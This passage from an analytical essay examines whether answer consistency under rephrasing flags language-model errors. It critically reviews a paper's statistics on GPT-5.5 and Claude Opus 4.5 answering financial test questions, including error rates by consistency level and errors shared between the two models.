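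These figures are calculated across questions. Testing whether some other signal could pick out a better answer to the same question requires questions with both correct and incorrect samples, as in Korman's comparison.

If a base model is available, marked answers also help separate collapse from systematic error. Suppose the post-trained model has high agreement on 100 marked questions and gets 70 right. If the base model favoured the same answers with a probability of about 0.70 each, post-training mainly raised the agreement without improving the answers. If the base model already gave each of the 30 wrong answers a probability of 0.90 or more, they were systematic errors before post-training.

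*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, October 2026) graded models' answers and also tested whether they changed when the questions were rephrased. Despite the title, the models answered questions rather than judging other models' answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 200 questions from each of four financial test sets. The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrase, translation, new option orders and irrelevant extra text. For each kind of change, they made three variants and scored the consistency of the answers to the original and the variants from 0 to 1.

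| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Answers with low consistency were nearly six times as likely to be wrong as answers with high consistency, so low consistency was a good warning sign. Accepting only answers with high consistency reduced the error rate less sharply, from 8.7% to 5.8%. The paper emphasises that this filter would let through most of the errors, since 60% of them had high consistency. But about 90% of all answers had high consistency, so a filter that accepted the same number of answers at random would have let through about 90% of the errors.

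The paper also reports that 77.7% of the consistent errors were the same wrong answer every time, and that changing the threshold made little difference. Both findings follow largely from the scoring. With four answers, a unanimous set scores 1 and a three-to-one split scores 0.59, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same unanimous multiple-choice answers. The counts fit this explanation, since 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors were identical and the same number came from the three multiple-choice sets.

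The two models also shared many errors. Of the 4,264 items both had answered, both were wrong on 282, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. On 159 of those 282 items, both models were also consistent. Some of this overlap arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two models are always right on the same half of the questions, and each is wrong on 10% of the other half, independently of the other model. Both will be wrong on 0.5% of all questions even if they share no misconceptions, which is twice the 0.25% that independence would predict from their overall error rates of 5%.

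Zhang, Gondara and Novikova conclude that combining models doesn't detect these errors. This conclusion is too strong, because they don't report how many consistent errors only one of the models made, and comparing the two models could have flagged those. Their recommendation to grade a small sample before relying on consistency in a new field is better supported. Even within finance, the share of errors with high consistency ranged from 48% on the easiest professional exam to 83% on questions that required a calculated number, although the 83% may partly reflect a different way of scoring free-form answers.
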